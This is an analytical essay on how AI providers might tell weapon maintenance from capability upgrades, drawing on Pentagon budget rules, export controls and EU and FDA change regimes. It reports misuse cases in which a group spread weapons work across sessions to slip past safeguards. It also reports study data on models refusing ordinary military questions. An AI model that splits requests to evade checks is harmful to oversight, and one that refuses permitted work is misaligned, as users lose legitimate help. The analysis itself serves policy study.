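The Pentagon measures such changes against a baseline it sends Congress each year, a table of what each budget line received after cuts and additions. The Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) went to the congressional committees in March.

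Officials may move modest sums between lines without asking for approval first. In the Army's operation and maintenance account, the 2026 limit on moves between budget activities is $15 million. But according to the Department of Defense's *Budget Execution Flexibilities and the Reprogramming Process*, officials may not do this to fund a new start, end a development project or change what Congress intended. An older Department of Defense form for requesting written approval lists starting a new "modification" among the reasons for a request.

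The Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation Volume 3, Chapter 6* (2015) lets officials ask to move larger sums only if the new purpose is more urgent than the old one and arises from an unforeseen military need. They may not ask to move money to something Congress has already refused to fund. For example, a manager can't use money left over from spare parts to pay for a range extension that Congress has voted down.

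A manager can still avoid the rule by choosing a budget line's name carefully. Almost any improvement looks like a continuation if the line is called "missile improvements", but this is much harder to claim if the line names one new processor. Managers have more reason to present work as a continuation when the regular budget is late and Congress passes temporary funding. The law that ended the 2025 government shutdown barred the Pentagon from new or accelerated production of certain projects until the full budget passed, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 5371*.

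New-start rules protect congressional oversight, so they apply to work that is new to Congress, regardless of its military effect. Replacing a wiring harness could be a new start, even though a dangerous improvement that Congress funded three years ago is not.

### When an upgrade needs live-fire tests

In 1986 Congress required the Pentagon to test certain new weapons realistically before producing them in quantity, and a year later it extended the requirement to upgrades. Testers fire likely enemy munitions at vehicles loaded with fuel and ammunition, and fire missiles at targets equipped for combat.

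Section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code now calls certain weapon upgrades "covered product improvement programs". A change to a missile qualifies if it is "likely to affect significantly" the missile's lethality. A change to a major vehicle, aircraft or other system with features that protect its users qualifies if it is likely to affect survivability significantly. The Pentagon must finish the lethality or survivability tests before going beyond *low-rate initial production*, the small first batches made while officials decide whether to order more.

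Whether a change needs live-fire tests depends on what it does, regardless of its price or what officials call it. A cheap new fuze could need them if it made a missile much deadlier, while a billion-dollar radio upgrade might not. The law also covers changes that make a weapon worse, because it is meant to catch such mistakes. Extra fuel tanks that made an armoured vehicle easier to burn, for example, would significantly affect its survivability.

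Cutting the example missile's typical miss from 10 metres to 3 would probably qualify, because a closer hit does more damage. The processor would not qualify if it really behaves identically. Extending the range is harder to classify, because the missile reaches more targets but may have the same effect on each one.

The rule's weak point is that the defence secretary decides whether an effect is likely to be significant. The weapon's own budget pays for the tests, so its managers have a financial reason to describe the effect as small. The secretary can also waive the tests by certifying to Congress, normally before full development begins, that they would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical", and must explain how the Pentagon will judge the weapon instead. Upgrades also get slightly easier treatment than new weapons. Full production of a new missile must wait for a report to Congress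 on the tests, but production of an upgrade has to wait only for the tests.

### What makes a part like for like?

Engineers deal with the same problem for each part of a weapon. In American defence programmes they traditionally keep three baselines. The *functional baseline* records what the whole weapon must do, the *allocated baseline* divides those requirements among its components, and the *product baseline* describes the finished design in enough detail to build it. Any change to an approved baseline must follow an agreed procedure, usually through a board that includes engineers, testers and maintenance staff.

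Contractors have long sorted proposed changes into two classes. A *Class I* change affects something the customer has approved, such as performance, safety, cost or how parts connect, and needs the government's consent. A *Class II* change, such as correcting a drawing or substituting an equivalent material, does not need consent, but an official normally checks that the contractor has classified it correctly. This check matters because contractors know the design best but also want to avoid delay.

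The usual standard for an interchangeable part is *form, fit and function*, which Raytheon used for the AMRAAM's circuit cards. The standard mainly protects safety and supply, since a technician has to be able to install the new part without redesigning the rest of the missile, but it doesn't measure military capability.

A new part can therefore pass all three tests and still make later improvements possible, as those cards did. A manufacturer that wanted to hide an upgrade could install a far more powerful chip as a like-for-like replacement, then a year later release software that uses the spare capacity. The software would be a Class I change if it altered approved performance, but a reviewer who saw only the chip replacement would have no reason to object.

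The American arms export regulations (ITAR) partly separate upkeep from improvement by distinguishing an item's function from its *performance capability*, which they define as how effectively the item does its job, with speed and accuracy among the examples. A seeker that finds targets twice as accurately as its predecessor has the same function but a different performance capability. When exporters argue that a part is equivalent to an ordinary uncontrolled one, the two parts have to match in both function and performance capability.

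Accounting rules draw the line more loosely. When the Pentagon sells old ammunition from its stocks, one regulation lets it treat a different round as a replacement in kind if Congress has already approved the round and it offers "the same warfighting mission capability". The regulation also lists replacing an M-48 tank with an M-60 as an example of an acceptable substitute that is not identical. Such substitutes are subject to stricter budget reporting.

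Form and fit mean very little for software, because a program has no shape and almost any program can be made to connect to another. Whether a software change counts as upkeep or improvement therefore depends almost entirely on function and performance, which someone has to test.

### What happens when an exported weapon improves

Under the Arms Export Control Act, the US government notifies Congress of large proposed arms sales. Years can pass between the notice and the delivery, and the weapon may improve in the meantime. If its capability or the sensitivity of its technology rises above what Congress was told, section 36(b)(5) requires the president to report the change at least 45 days before delivery. The report must describe the improvement, explain its significance and justify it.

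The duty lasts for ten years after the original notice. If the improvement costs more than a set amount, the president must send Congress a new formal notification, as though it were a separate sale, which gives Congress another chance to object.

The baseline here is a description given to politicians. Officials can apply it easily by comparing two documents, but it also encourages vague descriptions. If the first notice described a missile "with future software updates", an official could argue that this already included a longer range. Splitting an improvement into cheaper packages might avoid a new formal notification, although each package that raised the capability would still require a report.

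The Missile Technology Control Regime sets a fixed threshold instead. More than thirty governments use this arrangement, which is not a treaty, to coordinate their controls on missile exports. They apply the strictest controls to rockets and unmanned aircraft, including cruise missiles, that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and are supposed to approve these exports only rarely. They have more discretion over missiles that fly as far with a lighter payload.

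Under a fixed threshold, the effect of an upgrade depends on the missile's starting range. A 15 per cent extension takes a missile with a 500-kilogram payload from 200 kilometres to 230, which is still below the threshold. If the missile started at 270 kilometres, the same extension would take it to about 310, which is above the threshold.

Payload complicates the 300-kilometre threshold, because a missile usually flies farther with less weight. For example, a missile advertised as carrying 700 kilograms for 260 kilometres might fly well beyond 300 kilometres with a payload of 500 kilograms. The regime's members therefore agreed to consider the trade-off between range and payload when they review an export, and not only the advertised figures.

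Export officials also calculate a weapon's range from its design, using the flight path that takes it farthest, even if the buyer promises to fly it only short distances. This method handles hidden capacity better than the Pentagon's envelope rule does. If software unlocks a longer flight that a missile's motor and shape always allowed, the Pentagon would count that as a larger envelope, but an export official who had calculated the range properly would have included the longer flight from the start.

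Accuracy matters little under the regime. It controls guidance sets that can land a missile within about 3.3 per cent of its range from the target, which is 10 kilometres at a range of 300 kilometres. A missile that lands within 10 metres already meets that threshold, so improving its accuracy to 3 metres doesn't change how the rule treats it. The founding governments were worried about nuclear weapons, which may devastate a city even if they miss by several kilometres.

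Fixed numerical limits also encourage manufacturers to design weapons that fall just below them. India and Russia long advertised their BrahMos cruise missile with a range of 290 kilometres. After India joined the regime in 2016, the two countries developed versions with considerably longer ranges.

### Why software doesn't fit the accounts

Budget officials built their categories around physical equipment, which a factory designs, then makes, then repairs. Programmers often design, build and repair software at the same time. A single release can correct a fault, close a security hole and add a function, and one team may write it all in two weeks.

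The Pentagon's financial regulation offers a test for information technology. A release counts as maintenance if it is an iteration of the basic version and involves neither "significant performance improvements" nor "extensive testing". Research money pays for major upgrades that increase the performance envelope. Minor improvements made during routine maintenance can also count as maintenance, so small gains in function may pass as upkeep, unlike small extensions of a redesigned missile's envelope. The passage mainly concerns systems that are not embedded in weapons, but it shows how officials distinguish upkeep from improvement.

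The same passage requires managers to divide a broad project into separate tasks and charge each to the right account. They would have to budget separately for each of the five missile jobs in a block upgrade, even if the engineers never separated them in the code. This makes the improvements visible, but some of the bookkeeping is artificial. If a programmer spends a day on a function that both corrects misfires and supports target selection, no accountant can determine how much of that day was maintenance.

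Officials sometimes move software between budget categories in good faith. In the 2026 budget, at the Army's request, Congress shifted about $364 million for network-management licences and software-based automation from procurement to operation and maintenance. Most of the money was for licences, and none was described as weapons work.

In the 2021 fiscal year the Pentagon began a more ambitious reform, a pilot known as Budget Activity 8 that lets selected programmes pay for developing, buying and maintaining software from a single line in the research account. Managers reported that they could respond faster and spent less effort matching tasks to accounts. But congressional appropriators held back from a general expansion and asked for measurable evidence, which is hard to produce without comparable programmes outside the pilot. In 2024 a commission that Congress had set up to study defence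 budgeting recommended letting any of the three accounts pay for software throughout its life.

The pilot is the best evidence against using budget labels to identify upgrades. If the organisation with the most practice at separating maintenance from development finds the distinction wasteful for software, outsiders will struggle to apply it. The evidence is limited, though, because managers wanted relief from an accounting rule. Paying for both kinds of work from one budget line doesn't make them the same, since a tester can still measure whether a missile flies farther after an update.

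AI makes such updates cheaper to produce, and the Pentagon has begun to regulate that work directly. Its instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction encourages using AI to modernise software but treats the resulting code as "unverified input". Developers remain accountable for the code and must put it through the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions.

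That last requirement does not depend on whether a change is upkeep or improvement. An AI-written repair to the missile's firing sequence would surely need a person's approval, while an AI-written improvement to a maintenance display might not. This is sensible for safety, since a careless bug fix can be as deadly as a careless upgrade.

The instruction also directs software teams to record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used. According to Harper, this record becomes part of a larger package of evidence about the software. Years later, an inspector could use it to find out whether a model had helped write a particular release, but would also need the old performance figures to tell whether that release had maintained the missile or improved it.

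## Which tests could an AI provider use?

An AI provider could use at least six tests to decide which work on existing weapons to restrict, and these tests give conflicting results for each of the five missile jobs. The right choice depends on the provider's goal. A provider that wants no part in killing has reason to refuse nearly all engineering work on weapons, even repairs, while one that only wants people to stay in control of force can accept most of it. A provider that wants to avoid making weapons deadlier has to combine several tests and compare each change with a fixed version of the weapon.

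### What is the rule for?

Some people want an AI company to *stay out of killing*. On this view, anyone who helps make a missile work shares responsibility for what it hits, and it makes no difference to the victims whether the missile was new or repaired. This aim also leads to a simple rule, since nobody has to measure whether the weapon has improved.

Lucy Suchman's criticism of OpenAI in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) supports this view. She objected to separating the weapon from the "sociotechnical system" around it, which includes command and control. Her argument concerned warfighting platforms, but it applies to maintenance at least as well. A missile eventually stops working without maintenance, so its ability to kill depends partly on the depot and its test equipment.

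Providers would find it hard to decide how much indirect help to refuse. The Intercept pointed out that language models could help with "killing-adjacent tasks" such as writing code and processing procurement orders, and that even peaceful help supports an institution whose main purpose is lethality. By that reasoning, a provider should also refuse to check a missile manufacturer's invoices.

Few companies that sell to armed forces could accept this. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and lists intelligence analysis among the military's uses of Claude. Intelligence analysis can contribute to a strike more directly than a new processor in an old missile does. So Anthropic's general purpose can't be to stay out of killing, although its public weapons rules read as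 if it were. They may read that way because they also apply to customers Anthropic knows nothing about, whereas it can negotiate safeguards with a government.

A provider might instead want to *avoid adding lethal capability*. Other governments have already prepared for existing missiles, and keeping those missiles as they are leaves nobody worse off. Extending their range threatens people who used to be out of reach, and rivals may respond with new weapons. A provider with this aim takes responsibility for what its model changes, so it can still help a manufacturer keep ageing missiles safe.

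Suchman's objection is hardest to answer here, because upkeep also adds to what an army can do. When the US Army returned nearly 1,900 unserviceable Stinger missiles to its inventory, it had more missiles to fire, whether or not each one performed better. A defender of this aim has to compare the weapon with the version its owner approved, rather than with the unusable weapon it would otherwise have become. That comparison is reasonable if the army could have done the upkeep without AI, because the model then mostly saves money, but less reasonable if the army would otherwise have thrown the missiles away.

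The remaining aim is to *preserve human control over force*. An operator, unlike software, can notice a school bus, refuse an order and stand trial afterwards. A limit on autonomy also draws on an AI company's expertise, because the company knows more about unreliable software than about missile ranges or diplomacy. The limit is narrow enough to leave most defence work open. But a provider with only this aim would have to accept work on a missile with twice the range and ten times the explosive power, as long as an operator picked every target. The operator's choice can also become a formality if software draws up the target list and the operator has only seconds to review it.

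### Does better accuracy spare civilians?

Accuracy is the hardest improvement for a provider to judge, because it can make a weapon both deadlier and less harmful to bystanders. A missile that typically lands within 3 metres of its target instead of 10 endangers much less ground, because the smaller circle has only 9 per cent of the area. Its owner may also need fewer missiles or a smaller warhead for the same job, as American officials argued for the B61-12 bomb. If a provider refuses the work, the army keeps the less accurate missile, and people who live near its targets remain in greater danger.

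The usual reply is that better accuracy makes commanders more willing to use a weapon. A commander who would never fire a missile accurate to 10 metres at a building beside a clinic might fire one accurate to 3 metres. Suppose that 100 strikes with the old missile would kill 40 bystanders, and that better guidance halves this to 20. If commanders then approve 250 strikes instead of 100, 50 bystanders would die. Halving the bystander deaths per strike reduces total bystander deaths only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

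Accuracy also helps only when someone has picked the right target. If someone mistakes a wedding party for a military convoy, a missile that lands within 3 metres makes the mistake deadlier. Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the errors and biases of language models could make military operations imprecise and cause more civilian casualties. She was discussing models that armed forces use in war, not coding assistants in a factory.

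A provider can't know in advance which effect will be larger, because that depends on who owns the missile and how cautiously they use it. If it wants to avoid adding lethal capability, it should treat better accuracy as added capability and weigh the humanitarian argument as grounds for an exception. That argument would be much stronger if, for example, the manufacturer also fitted a smaller warhead.

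### Six tests and what each one covers

Each test is a question about the finished work. If the answer is yes, the provider applies its restriction, either a refusal or a request for approval.

1. **Activity.** Is this work on a weapon, or on a part, program or tool made for one? The size and purpose of the change make no difference.
2. **Function.** Does the work touch a part or program that aims, controls or delivers force? The answer can be yes even if the part behaves as before.
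3. **Performance.** Will the weapon fly farther or faster, strike more accurately or work in harsher conditions than the best figures in its baseline?
4. **Mission.** Will the weapon serve a military requirement, or attack a class of target, that its baseline does not include?
5. **Control.** Will software select targets that an operator selects in the baseline version?
6. **Official trigger.** Does the change require a new government review of the weapon? The policy has to name the review.

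The performance test needs the words "best figures" because specifications usually state minimum performance. If the original contract required the missile to land within 10 metres of its target, an upgraded missile that lands within 3 metres also complies, and the manufacturer could claim that nothing had changed.

A provider could make the control test stricter by also considering whether a person can stop the weapon. Anthropic already has such a rule for civilian machines that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, and the machine must stop or remain in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Anthropic bans work on weapons under a separate rule, but a similar test for weapons would cover a drone that continues its attack after the radio link fails, even if the pilot chose the target.

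The activity test suits a provider that wants to stay out of killing, and the control test suits one that wants to preserve human control. A provider that doesn't want to help create new lethal capability needs at least the performance and mission tests. The function test is a compromise that lets a provider help with a bomber's engines but not its bombs.

The official trigger test leaves the judgement to a government, which usually knows far more about the weapon than the provider does. But a provider that relied only on official reviews would have no standard of its own, and its customer could loosen the rule by changing the review. Khlaaf saw a similar weakness in OpenAI's 2024 policy. She thought it emphasised compliance with the law over safety, and pointed out that developing weapons is often lawful.

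### The five jobs under each test

The verdicts in the table are inferences from the definitions above. The last row assumes that the missile belongs to the Pentagon and that the policy counts both legal review and senior review.

| Test | Identical processor | Misfire repair | 15 per cent more range | Miss cut from 10 metres to 3 | Software that chooses targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
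| Function | Yes | Yes | Depends on the part | Yes | Yes |
| Performance | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mission | No | No | Depends on the targets | Depends on the targets | Depends on the targets |
| Control | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Official trigger | Arguably, legal review | Arguably, legal review | Legal review | Legal review | Legal and senior review |

The processor counts under the function test because it runs the software that steers the missile. Extending the missile's range is a less clear case. New steering software would count, but if the upgrade is a bigger motor, a manufacturer could argue that it only moves the missile. The provider could reply that the motor delivers force by carrying the warhead to its target.

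The most worrying answer in the table is the "no" for target-choosing software under the performance test. The software doesn't improve the missile's range or accuracy, so a provider that measured only physical performance would refuse to help extend the range slightly but would help make the missile autonomous. The mission test might not help either, because the missile could still attack the same kinds of target that operators chose before.

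The results in the official trigger row depend heavily on which review the policy names. Of the five jobs, only the software that chooses targets would count if the policy named only senior review, but all five would count if it named any new safety test.

#### Why the misfire repair divides the tests

The misfire repair and the identical processor receive the same six verdicts, although the repair may do far more for the army. Suppose the army has 1,000 missiles and one in five fails to fire, so 800 work. If the repair cuts failures to one in fifty, 980 will work. Without the repair, the army would have to buy another 225 of the faulty missiles to get the same result. None of the six tests counts that gain, because each working missile has the same range, accuracy, targets and operator as before.

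A provider that wants to stay out of killing has a strong reason to refuse this job, since the repair matters only when someone fires the missile. For a provider that wants to avoid adding capability, the decision depends on the original specification. If the army ordered missiles that fire 98 times out of 100 and received worse ones, the repair gives the army what it had already approved. If the army knowingly accepted one failure in five, the repair makes the missile better than the approved design.

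The provider could settle such cases by adding reliability to the performance test and comparing the repaired missile's reliability with the figure the customer originally approved. It should also consider the crew's safety. A missile that stays on its launcher after a command to fire may endanger the people who have to remove it, and a ban on the repair would leave them at risk.

#### Why the accuracy job divides them

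The two tests lead to different decisions on the accuracy job because they serve different aims. Under the performance test, the provider restricts the job because the missile can now destroy targets that it would often have missed, but under the control test, the provider permits it because the operator still decides what to attack.

Under the mission test, the result depends on which targets the army attacks with the more accurate missile. If the targets stay the same, the upgrade may mainly reduce the damage around them. If the army adds small or hardened targets, or targets it used to consider too close to homes, the missile has a new mission. A provider convinced by the humanitarian argument could allow the accuracy work on condition that the target list stays the same. But the army controls the list, may keep it secret, and can change it long after the engineers have finished.

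#### Combining the tests

A provider that wants to allow upkeep but restrict new capability could restrict any job for which the answer to the performance, mission or control test is yes. This rule would allow the manufacturer to replace the processor and repair the misfire, but would restrict the other three jobs. Two of the tests could produce the same result on their own, but not reliably. The mission test would do so only if each of those three jobs added a new requirement or class of target. The official trigger would do so only if the Pentagon's lawyers decided that neither the new processor nor the repair needed a new legal review.

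### What happens when a change comes in small steps?

A performance test needs a margin, because two missiles from the same factory never fly exactly the same distance. Suppose a provider allows changes of up to 5 per cent. The manufacturer then releases five software updates, each extending the missile's range by 4 per cent. The table starts from a range of 100, in any unit.

| Update | New range | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the original |
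|---|---|---|---|
| First | 104.0 | 4 per cent | 4.0 per cent |
| Second | 108.2 | 4 per cent | 8.2 per cent |
| Third | 112.5 | 4 per cent | 12.5 per cent |
| Fourth | 117.0 | 4 per cent | 17.0 per cent |
| Fifth | 121.7 | 4 per cent | 21.7 per cent |

Every update passes if the provider compares it with the previous version, but together the updates make the missile fly about 22 per cent farther and reach 48 per cent more area from the same launch point. The manufacturer could complete the 15 per cent range increase in three steps of slightly less than 5 per cent each. Cutting the typical miss from 10 metres to 3 would take 24 steps of 5 per cent, which a team that releases software every two weeks could finish within a year. The manufacturer may not intend to deceive anyone, since good engineers improve software a little at a time anyway.

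One remedy is a *fixed baseline*, where the provider compares every update with a version recorded on a particular date, as negotiators did for missiles in SALT II. The second update in the table then breaks the limit, because the missile flies 8.2 per cent farther than the original.

The provider should still record a new baseline whenever it knowingly approves a change above the limit, but only then. If it approved a 10 per cent increase and kept the old baseline, every later bug fix would appear to exceed the limit. The new baseline should list every figure that matters, so that an approval for longer range doesn't also cover an improvement in accuracy that nobody mentioned.

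Another remedy is *cumulative counting*, in which the provider adds up all the changes since the baseline, including changes of different kinds. A missile might gain 4 per cent in range, 4 per cent in speed and 4 per cent in accuracy. Each figure stays within 5 per cent of the fixed baseline, but the total is 12 per cent. This total is a crude measure, since a gain in speed may matter much less than one in accuracy. A provider could still use it to decide when someone should review the whole weapon again. The count has to include work by other suppliers, or the manufacturer could keep each company's total low by alternating updates between two companies' models.

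Percentages don't help measure control, but a step-by-step transfer of control is easier to spot. A series of updates might first let software outline vehicles on the operator's screen, then rank them, then recommend one. The next update might let the software attack the recommended vehicle unless the operator objects within ten seconds. The control test covers that update, however little code it contains, because the update changes who selects the target. The earlier updates pass, although each makes the operator more dependent on the software. A provider that compared them with a fixed baseline would at least see how much the operator's job had shrunk.

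### What can providers borrow from civil regulation?

Regulators of civilian AI have to decide when an updated system becomes a new one. The European Union's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment*, a check against its legal requirements, for *high-risk* systems such as those that rank job applicants. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it can serve only as a model for weapons rules. Its rules for high-risk systems will apply from late 2027 or 2028, so authorities have little experience with them.

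#### The EU's "substantial modification"

*Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a *substantial modification* as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the modification must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or change its intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, this applies even if the current user keeps using it. A similar rule for weapons would cover an upgrade to missiles already in an army's depot as well as the sale of new ones.

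The EU definition resembles the mission test, since a new purpose can make a system new even if nobody changes its code. Schnurr's example is a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants and then uses the same system to assess employees for promotion. The missile's manufacturer might likewise add a class of vehicle to a settings file without changing the software, and a provider that looked only for new code would miss the change.

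The EU rule can also be stricter than the performance test. *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. Moving a missile's old software to a new processor is a similar change, so the manufacturer couldn't assume that an EU-style rule would exempt the move just because engineers expected identical behaviour.

A new assessment can reuse earlier findings. The EU's Blue Guide, which explains the EU's product rules, says that manufacturers don't have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect. It also lets them treat software updates as maintenance if the updates don't affect compliance. An AI provider could likewise review only how a new processor affects a missile's behaviour and accept the earlier findings about the missile's motor and warhead.

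The EU approach works less well when several systems depend on one another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses the estimate to set its alarms. An update to the first can make the second less reliable, even if nobody has changed the second. An assessment of a missile alone could likewise miss a change in the systems that send it targets.

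Schnurr suggests that regulators consider a periodic check on whether several minor updates together amount to a substantial modification. He warns that this would create extra compliance work, and recommends that routine updates otherwise stay outside the rule. His paper belongs to a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and companies like these would benefit from lighter rules. His suggestion is more credible because such companies might prefer to avoid the check.

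He also points out that general-purpose AI lacks an assessed baseline, because nobody has assessed it for a specific purpose. The same applies to a language model in a missile manufacturer's office. The provider's documents describe only the model, so the provider would have to get a baseline for the missile from the manufacturer.

#### The FDA's plans for future changes

The US medical-device regulator, the FDA, lets manufacturers get approval for some changes before they make them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, their effects, and how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each significant modification (McDermott+,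 *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*).

The EU has a similar exception for AI systems that continue to learn. Changes to these systems do not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned them and had them assessed at the start.

A missile manufacturer could submit such a plan to its AI provider. The plan might cover three years of moving old software to new processors, correcting faults and keeping the missile working against new enemy decoys. It would set out the trials for each update, limit the total gain in range or accuracy across all updates, and commit the manufacturer to keeping the operator's role the same. The provider could approve the whole plan once, and the engineers would return only for work outside it.

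This arrangement suits software well because developers can correct an urgent fault without waiting for permission. It also makes small steps easier to control if the limits apply to the whole plan. But a vague plan would permit almost anything. A plan for "improvements to guidance", for example, could cover both correcting a fault and enabling a missile to choose its own targets. Schnurr notes that companies under the EU rule can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, and a missile manufacturer could do the same.

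A provider also has less power than a regulator. The FDA can keep an unapproved device off the American market, but an AI provider can only withdraw its model, and the manufacturer might then finish the missile with another company's model.

The bigger difference between medical devices and missiles is that missiles are meant to hurt people. The Blue Guide counts a higher level of risk as a sign of substantial modification, but a more accurate guidance system may reduce the risk to bystanders while increasing it for the people targeted. A provider that used this test would first have to decide whose risk to count.

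### Two sample clauses

The following clauses are examples and do not come from any company's policy. The strict one is for a provider that wants to avoid adding lethal capability, and the permissive one is for a provider that mainly wants to preserve human control.

> **Illustration of a strict clause**
>
> You may use our services to maintain or repair an existing conventional weapon only if the work keeps the weapon within its baseline. The baseline is the written record of the weapon's approved performance, reliability, targets and operator controls on the date of this contract. It changes only when we agree in writing.
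>
> Work goes beyond the baseline if, together with all other changes since that date, including those by other suppliers, it does any of these:
>
> - improves the weapon's range, speed, accuracy, reliability or destructive effect by more than 5 per cent over the approved figure
> - adds a mission or a class of target
> - transfers any target selection from an operator to software

> **Illustration of a permissive clause**
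>
> You may use our services for any lawful work on a conventional weapon, including improving its performance, if an operator still selects every target and keeps any existing power to stop an attack.
>
> You may not use our services to develop software that selects targets until the responsible government has approved the weapon for development and we have agreed in writing.

Under the strict clause, the manufacturer may replace the processor and repair the misfire, as long as the repaired missiles are no more than 5 per cent more reliable than the army originally required. It may not do the other three jobs. It may install one update that adds 4 per cent to the range, but not a second.

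The permissive clause allows the first four jobs and any number of range increases. It delays work on software that chooses targets until both the government and the provider have agreed. In one respect this is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which lets engineers write and test such software before formal development begins.

Both clauses permit the processor replacement, which Anthropic's public policy bans, so neither would satisfy a provider that wants to avoid contributing to killing. Such a provider could ban all engineering work on weapons and list repair and maintenance among the banned activities. It might still want an exception for engineers who are making an old missile safe to store or permanently dismantling it.

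## Can a provider tell which side of the line a request falls on?

A provider can often tell that a customer is working on a weapon, but can rarely tell from the requests alone whether the work maintains the weapon or improves it. The provider needs the manufacturer's records to compare a change with the weapon's baseline, and the manufacturer often isn't allowed to share them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to make that comparison in the enforcement cases they have published.

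### One fault, three possible purposes

Suppose an engineer gives a language model some old code and asks why its timer jumps back to zero after about 65 seconds. The program counts milliseconds and stores the count in 16 bits, which can't hold a number above 65,535. Using a larger counter fixes the problem. The model could give that answer without asking what the timer is for.

The engineer might work for a company that makes bread ovens. She might also be repairing the example missile, which misfires after waiting more than a minute on its launcher. Or she might be extending the missile's range by 15 per cent. The missile used to fly for at most 60 seconds, so the fault never appeared in flight, but at the same speed the longer flight lasts 69 seconds, so the fault could now appear.

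The provider would need to know the missile's approved flight time to tell the repair from the range extension, and the code might not include it. Even an engineer who wanted to help might not know it if she worked for a subcontractor that made only the timer.

Providers sometimes see more than a page of code. A coding agent, meaning a model that works directly in a project's files, may also read the requirements and test results stored there. The provider also has some information about the account, such as its location and earlier requests. But some business customers have *zero data retention*, which means the provider does not keep their requests. It can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't look back over six months of work to judge the project as a whole.

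### What providers have caught

OpenAI cut off a developer in January 2025 who had connected ChatGPT to a motorised rifle. The case was easy because his spoken commands and a widely shared video made the purpose obvious. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* described the video, in which he told the system that "we're under attack" and the rifle aimed and fired at nearby walls. OpenAI told Futurism that it had found the violation itself and contacted the developer before the site asked about it.

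*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the threat report that Anthropic cited when it rewrote its usage policy, describes six harder cases. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four involved developing weapons or their software, and the other two involved buying goods or gathering intelligence. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, so they do not show what ordinary misuse looks like or how much of it the company misses.

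The group in Yemen was developing a guided rocket and two types of longer-range missile. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, partly because no single session revealed the whole project. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Taken alone, that question looks much like the misfire repair.

Some of the cases suggest that a provider that sees enough of a project can apply a test based on human control or the weapon's mission without knowing the weapon's old specification. In one Russian case, freelancers were building software for a drone swarm, and Anthropic could see that it was meant to select and attack targets, including people, without a human decision. In a Chinese case, a researcher writing software for suppressing air defences changed the software's standard scenario midway through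 the project to 12 targets in Taiwan.

A performance test is different, because a provider can learn little from a range or a miss distance without knowing the figure it replaces. None of the six cases required Anthropic to distinguish upkeep from improvement. In at least three of them, the users had also broken Anthropic's rules on which countries it serves, which gave the company another reason to close the accounts.

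Anthropic also found that weapons work can occur alongside ordinary business. It linked nine accounts to the Russian freelancers, who had used eight of them only for civilian jobs. In the Russian procurement case, Anthropic wrote that the requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches "seem individually mundane". The company has since introduced new classifiers that automatically flag or block certain requests related to explosives and weapons development. They may catch more requests like those from Yemen, but a classifier given only the timer question has no more information than a person would.

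### How often models refuse military questions

A provider that cannot tell what requests are for may refuse too many of them. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published refusal rates. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask, and the researchers put them to 31 public models and three military ones. The table gives the results for six of the public models.

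| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded the question, gave no output or lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 per cent | 25.8 per cent | 7.6 per cent |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 per cent | 33.5 per cent | 19.9 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 per cent | 54.6 per cent | 3.0 per cent |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 per cent | 45.1 per cent | 15.7 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 per cent | 95.2 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
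| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 per cent | 98.2 per cent | 0.0 per cent |

These rates are a poor guide to how models handle military questions in general, because the veterans deliberately chose questions that models were likely to refuse. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if general ones look unhelpful. Newer models have since replaced several of those in the table. Still, the results show that companies differ widely, since one model answered two-thirds of the questions and another answered almost none.

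Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *ARMOR 2025*. None of the 21 models they tested refused more than about 1.7 per cent of 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. But they had removed violent wording from the questions, and choosing between three answers is a much tamer task than explaining how to do something. DeepSeek R1, the most willing public model in the first study, refused questions in nine of their twelve categories. So the choice of questions seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

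Neither study reports a refusal rate for requests to maintain or upgrade weapons, so the rate for jobs like the misfire repair is unknown. Johns and colleagues report that words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to set off some refusals, even though the questions were about obeying the rules. An honest description of a misfire is full of such words, whereas an engineer can describe a more accurate guidance algorithm almost entirely in mathematics. A model that reacts to vocabulary could therefore refuse the repair but help with the upgrade.

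### Where the provider cannot look

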